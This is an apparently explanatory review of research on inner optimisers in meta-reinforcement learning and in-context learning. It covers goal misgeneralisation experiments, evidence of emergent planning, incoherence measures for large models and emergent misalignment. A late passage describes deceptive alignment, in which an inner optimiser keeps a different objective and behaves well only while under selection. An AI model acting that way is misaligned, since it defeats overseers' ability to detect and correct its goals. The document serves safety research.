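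His toy example is a bandit whose arms return a list of numbers instead of a reward. A two-number version shows what can go wrong. Suppose each arm returns (*o*₁, *o*₂), the true reward is *o*₁, and the two numbers are always equal in training. Any estimate of the form

$$\hat r = w\,o_1 + (1-w)\,o_2$$

is then exactly right in training, whatever the value of *w*. If *o*₂ equals −*o*₁ at test time, the estimate becomes (2*w* − 1)*o*₁, which has the wrong sign whenever *w* is below one half. A network that explores well would then find the worst arm and keep pulling it. A network that had forgotten how to explore and pulled at random would earn more.

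Ordinary RL² does receive rewards at test time, so it could in principle correct this kind of mistake. But a network that has learned to ignore its reward input, as the heart collector may have, is much like the network in Leike's definition.

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that RL² is the normal case. Conjecture, an AI safety company, lists four conditions under which an inner RL algorithm emerges:

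- The agent's observations correlate with reward.
- They also correlate with its past actions.
- The agent has a memory that persists over time.
- It trains on a distribution of tasks.

Most RL training meets these conditions, especially on Conjecture's broad reading of the last two. On that reading, a single maze with random starting positions counts as a distribution of tasks, and an agent without internal memory may be able to use its environment as memory.

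These conditions allow an inner learning algorithm to appear but don't guarantee it. Lange and Sprekeler's networks met all four, yet many never learned anything within a lifetime because learning wouldn't have increased their reward. The heart collector also met all four, on the generous reading.

In any case, Conjecture doesn't consider RL² dangerous in itself. The concern is that scaled-up versions will learn to plan. Its main argument starts from the Bayesian account of meta-training, in which the network learns to choose an action *a* after a history *h* with probability

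$$P(a \mid h) = \int P(a \mid \psi, h)\,P(\psi \mid h)\,d\psi,$$

where ψ stands for the unknown features of the task. A network could approximate this by imagining several likely tasks, working out the best action in each and weighing the results, which looks a lot like planning. Conjecture concedes that a network might instead learn heuristics that give the answer directly. The ideal learner for the two-task bandit, which only keeps a count, is an example.

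### Learning, search and control

Users of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss their work, also argued at length about whether RL² is an inner optimiser. The argument began with an interview with Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. He said his group had trained recurrent networks on related tasks and was surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had appeared in the networks' activations. Some readers took this as evidence that inner optimisers arise easily and are hard to avoid.

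Critics replied that the result followed from basic RL theory. An agent that can't see which arm is best has to use its earlier results, so any good bandit policy depends on the history, just as a good Pong policy depends on where the ball is. The critics accepted that such a policy could be called a learning algorithm, but denied that it was evidence of search inside the network. Defenders answered that these networks track the statistics a Bayesian would need, rather than just repeating whichever action was last rewarded. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison of hidden states supports the defenders on that point, but tracking those statistics doesn't require search.

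Part of the disagreement was about what "optimiser" means. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which evaluates candidates and picks the best, from control, which steers towards a target as events unfold, as a thermostat does. Demski notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection. But controllers can also have the wrong target. The two-task bandit learner is a controller, and it looks for an arm that gives a reward more than half the time instead of the better arm.

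A controller is less alarming than a planner, however, because it can only use responses that training has already given it. Some forum participants thought that an inner RL algorithm would fall in between, because it could adapt to new situations, which a thermostat can't do. But narrowly trained networks mostly failed to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, which counts against this view, at least for networks of that kind. Another forum post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, argues that trained networks in general are much less likely to contain search than people believe.

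The forum discussion also suggested that inner algorithms are brittle because they are specialised, which is also what makes them fast. This would apply whether or not they contain any search. For example, OpenAI's Dactyl project used PPO to train a recurrent network that could quickly adjust to many variations of a robot hand. That network would be useless for the video game Dota 2, whereas PPO would still work there. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point, describing how a slow outer process tied to real success or failure trains a fast inner process that may be misguided.

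### Does brittleness make inner optimisers less dangerous?

A learner that becomes incompetent on unfamiliar tasks can't pursue a wrong goal very effectively there. If inner optimisers generally fail this way, this limits the harm they can do.

Some of the evidence fits. In an unfamiliar body, RL² with fixed weights did no better than an untrained network, and Shah and colleagues' agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down. In both cases the change removed the agent's skill as well as its reward.

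But agents can also remain surprisingly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained 108 small agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. They then placed each agent in mazes that contained two objects, for all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Nothing in training had determined these choices. To test whether the choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

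$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

An agent with erratic or circular preferences wouldn't fit this formula. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents had stable preferences among objects they had never had to compare in training, and shape usually influenced those preferences more than colour.

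Brittleness is reassuring only if the change that reveals the wrong goal also removes the skill needed to pursue it. A new body may well remove that skill, but new objects in a familiar kind of maze or a change in the reward alone do not. We don't know which kind of change an inner optimiser would be most likely to meet in practice.

### Or more dangerous?

One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that brittleness is a warning, because an agent may lose the right objective but keep its skill. The heart collector and the CoinRun agent are evidence that this can happen. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the idea. It defines two goals as ambiguous in an environment if they lead to the same behaviour there, and proves that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that is capable on new tasks but pursues the wrong goal.

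The result shows that training may end with the wrong goal, but it doesn't give the probability. It also doesn't require the agent to contain an optimiser. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes studies of goal misgeneralisation as the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously. That is too strong if a goal means an objective that the network represents and uses to guide a search. The CoinRun agent could have been following a fixed rule to run right and avoid obstacles, and the agents in Brown and Young's mazes a rule such as "go to the most cross-like shape".

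The worrying case would be a learner that still adapts well to an unfamiliar task but pursues the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues' agent, which copied its partner and visited coloured spheres in the wrong order, comes closest. It is unknown whether the agent was searching for ways to achieve a goal, and a rule to follow the partner would be enough to explain its behaviour.

### Or are these learners the wrong ones to study?

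The experiments would provide little evidence about inner optimisers if small recurrent agents don't optimise in the relevant sense. This is plausible for the simplest tasks, since keeping a count is enough for the two-task bandit and a fixed policy is enough for hearts and traps. The studies that measured brittleness generally recorded returns and paths, and did not test for search inside the networks.

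Small agents can learn to plan, however. In 2023, when the evidence for this was only behavioural, Conjecture called for someone to look inside such an agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using DRC, a recurrent agent trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They found representations of planning concepts in its activations, traced how plans formed there, and then altered the plans to check that this changed the agent's behaviour. The plans emerged together with the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time at test. The learned procedure closely resembled a search that works from both ends of a problem at once.

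This is much better evidence of inner search than improvement on bandit tasks. It removes the general objection that small networks trained without a planner can't plan, but it doesn't show that the RL² networks in the brittleness experiments planned. Knowing how an agent plans also doesn't tell us what it would pursue if its goal and the usual signs of that goal no longer occurred together.

Another reason to discount the experiments is that most of them used narrow training tasks. More varied training reduces brittleness, up to a point. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies transformers trained on only part of a space of tasks, and notes that success on the rest depends on how those tasks differ from the training tasks.

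Whether a learner acquires the intended goal depends less on the number of training tasks than on whether those tasks distinguish that goal from its substitutes. Ten thousand varied mazes would not distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner if the cheese were always in the same corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that a wrong goal is most serious when nearly all the tasks after deployment distinguish it from the intended one. Broad training could therefore make a learner much more capable without making its objective any more reliable.

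Even tasks that do separate the goals may not reveal which one the inner optimiser has. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an inner optimiser trained on sufficiently diverse tasks must eventually learn what the training reward is. It might then adopt that reward as its own objective or come to defer to it. It might also keep a different objective and behave well only because it is being selected for good behaviour, which they call deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment would require the network to have some model of its own training, an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Agents in grid worlds get almost no information about how they were trained, so experiments on them provide no evidence for or against deceptive alignment.

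### Large models that learn in context

A large language model with fixed weights can also improve at a task from what is in its context, and Leike's definition covers this case. He treats a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some examples of a task, as a few episodes of an inner RL problem. The model has to infer the goal from the examples, and it may plan well for the wrong one. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a mathematical proof that transformers can carry out reinforcement learning in context, even though they lack recurrence, but this doesn't settle what a particular model has learned. Kwon and colleagues found that false rewards usually work about as well as true ones, which suggests that much in-context improvement isn't reinforcement learning.

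The best recent support for the reassuring view comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail consistently, as a system with a wrong goal would, or unpredictably. Their measure starts from a standard decomposition of error:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

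Suppose a goal lies at +1 on a line and error is squared distance. An agent that always goes to −1 has an error of 4, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. An agent that goes to −1 or +1 at random has an error of 2, half of it variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

In most of their experiments, Hägele and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Longer answers to the same question were also less coherent than shorter ones, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the trend. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though these results were very noisy.

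In an experiment that bears directly on inner optimisers, they trained transformers to imitate an optimiser step by step as it minimised a simple function. These networks also became less coherent over more steps, and as they got larger, variance came to dominate their remaining error. It was evidently easier for them to imitate the optimiser well on average than to do so consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes a little beyond their evidence. Most of their tests would not reveal a misaligned goal, because a model with such a goal might have no reason to answer a science question wrongly. The models also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Finally, some of the recurrent learners' failures were highly coherent by the same measure. The VariBAD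 agent that followed a fixed path to the left wherever the goal was behaved very similarly to the agent that always goes to −1.

Large models also fail in nearly the opposite way to the RL² networks' meta-overfitting, by generalising too much from their training. In emergent misalignment, which *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses alongside goal misgeneralisation, further training on a narrow topic such as harmful advice makes a language model misbehave on many unrelated topics. This comes from changes to the weights, so it isn't evidence about what a fixed-weight learner does in its context. Brown and Young's agents may be a better guide to models that go through several stages of training. After being trained on one goal and then another, the agents still valued features of the first. These were small image-processing networks, though, and the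 analogy is loose.

Leike proposes continuing to train the model on the new tasks with a reward that people trust. This worked for RL² on most of the new task distributions in Xiong and colleagues' study, but it took millions of frames. Developers would also have to notice that the tasks had changed and prevent serious mistakes before the retraining took effect. Leike adds that a model can cause such a change itself. For example, a model that plays board games and insults its users may drive some of them away, leaving people who prefer different games, whose goals it misunderstands. The tasks could then shift faster than developers can update the reward.
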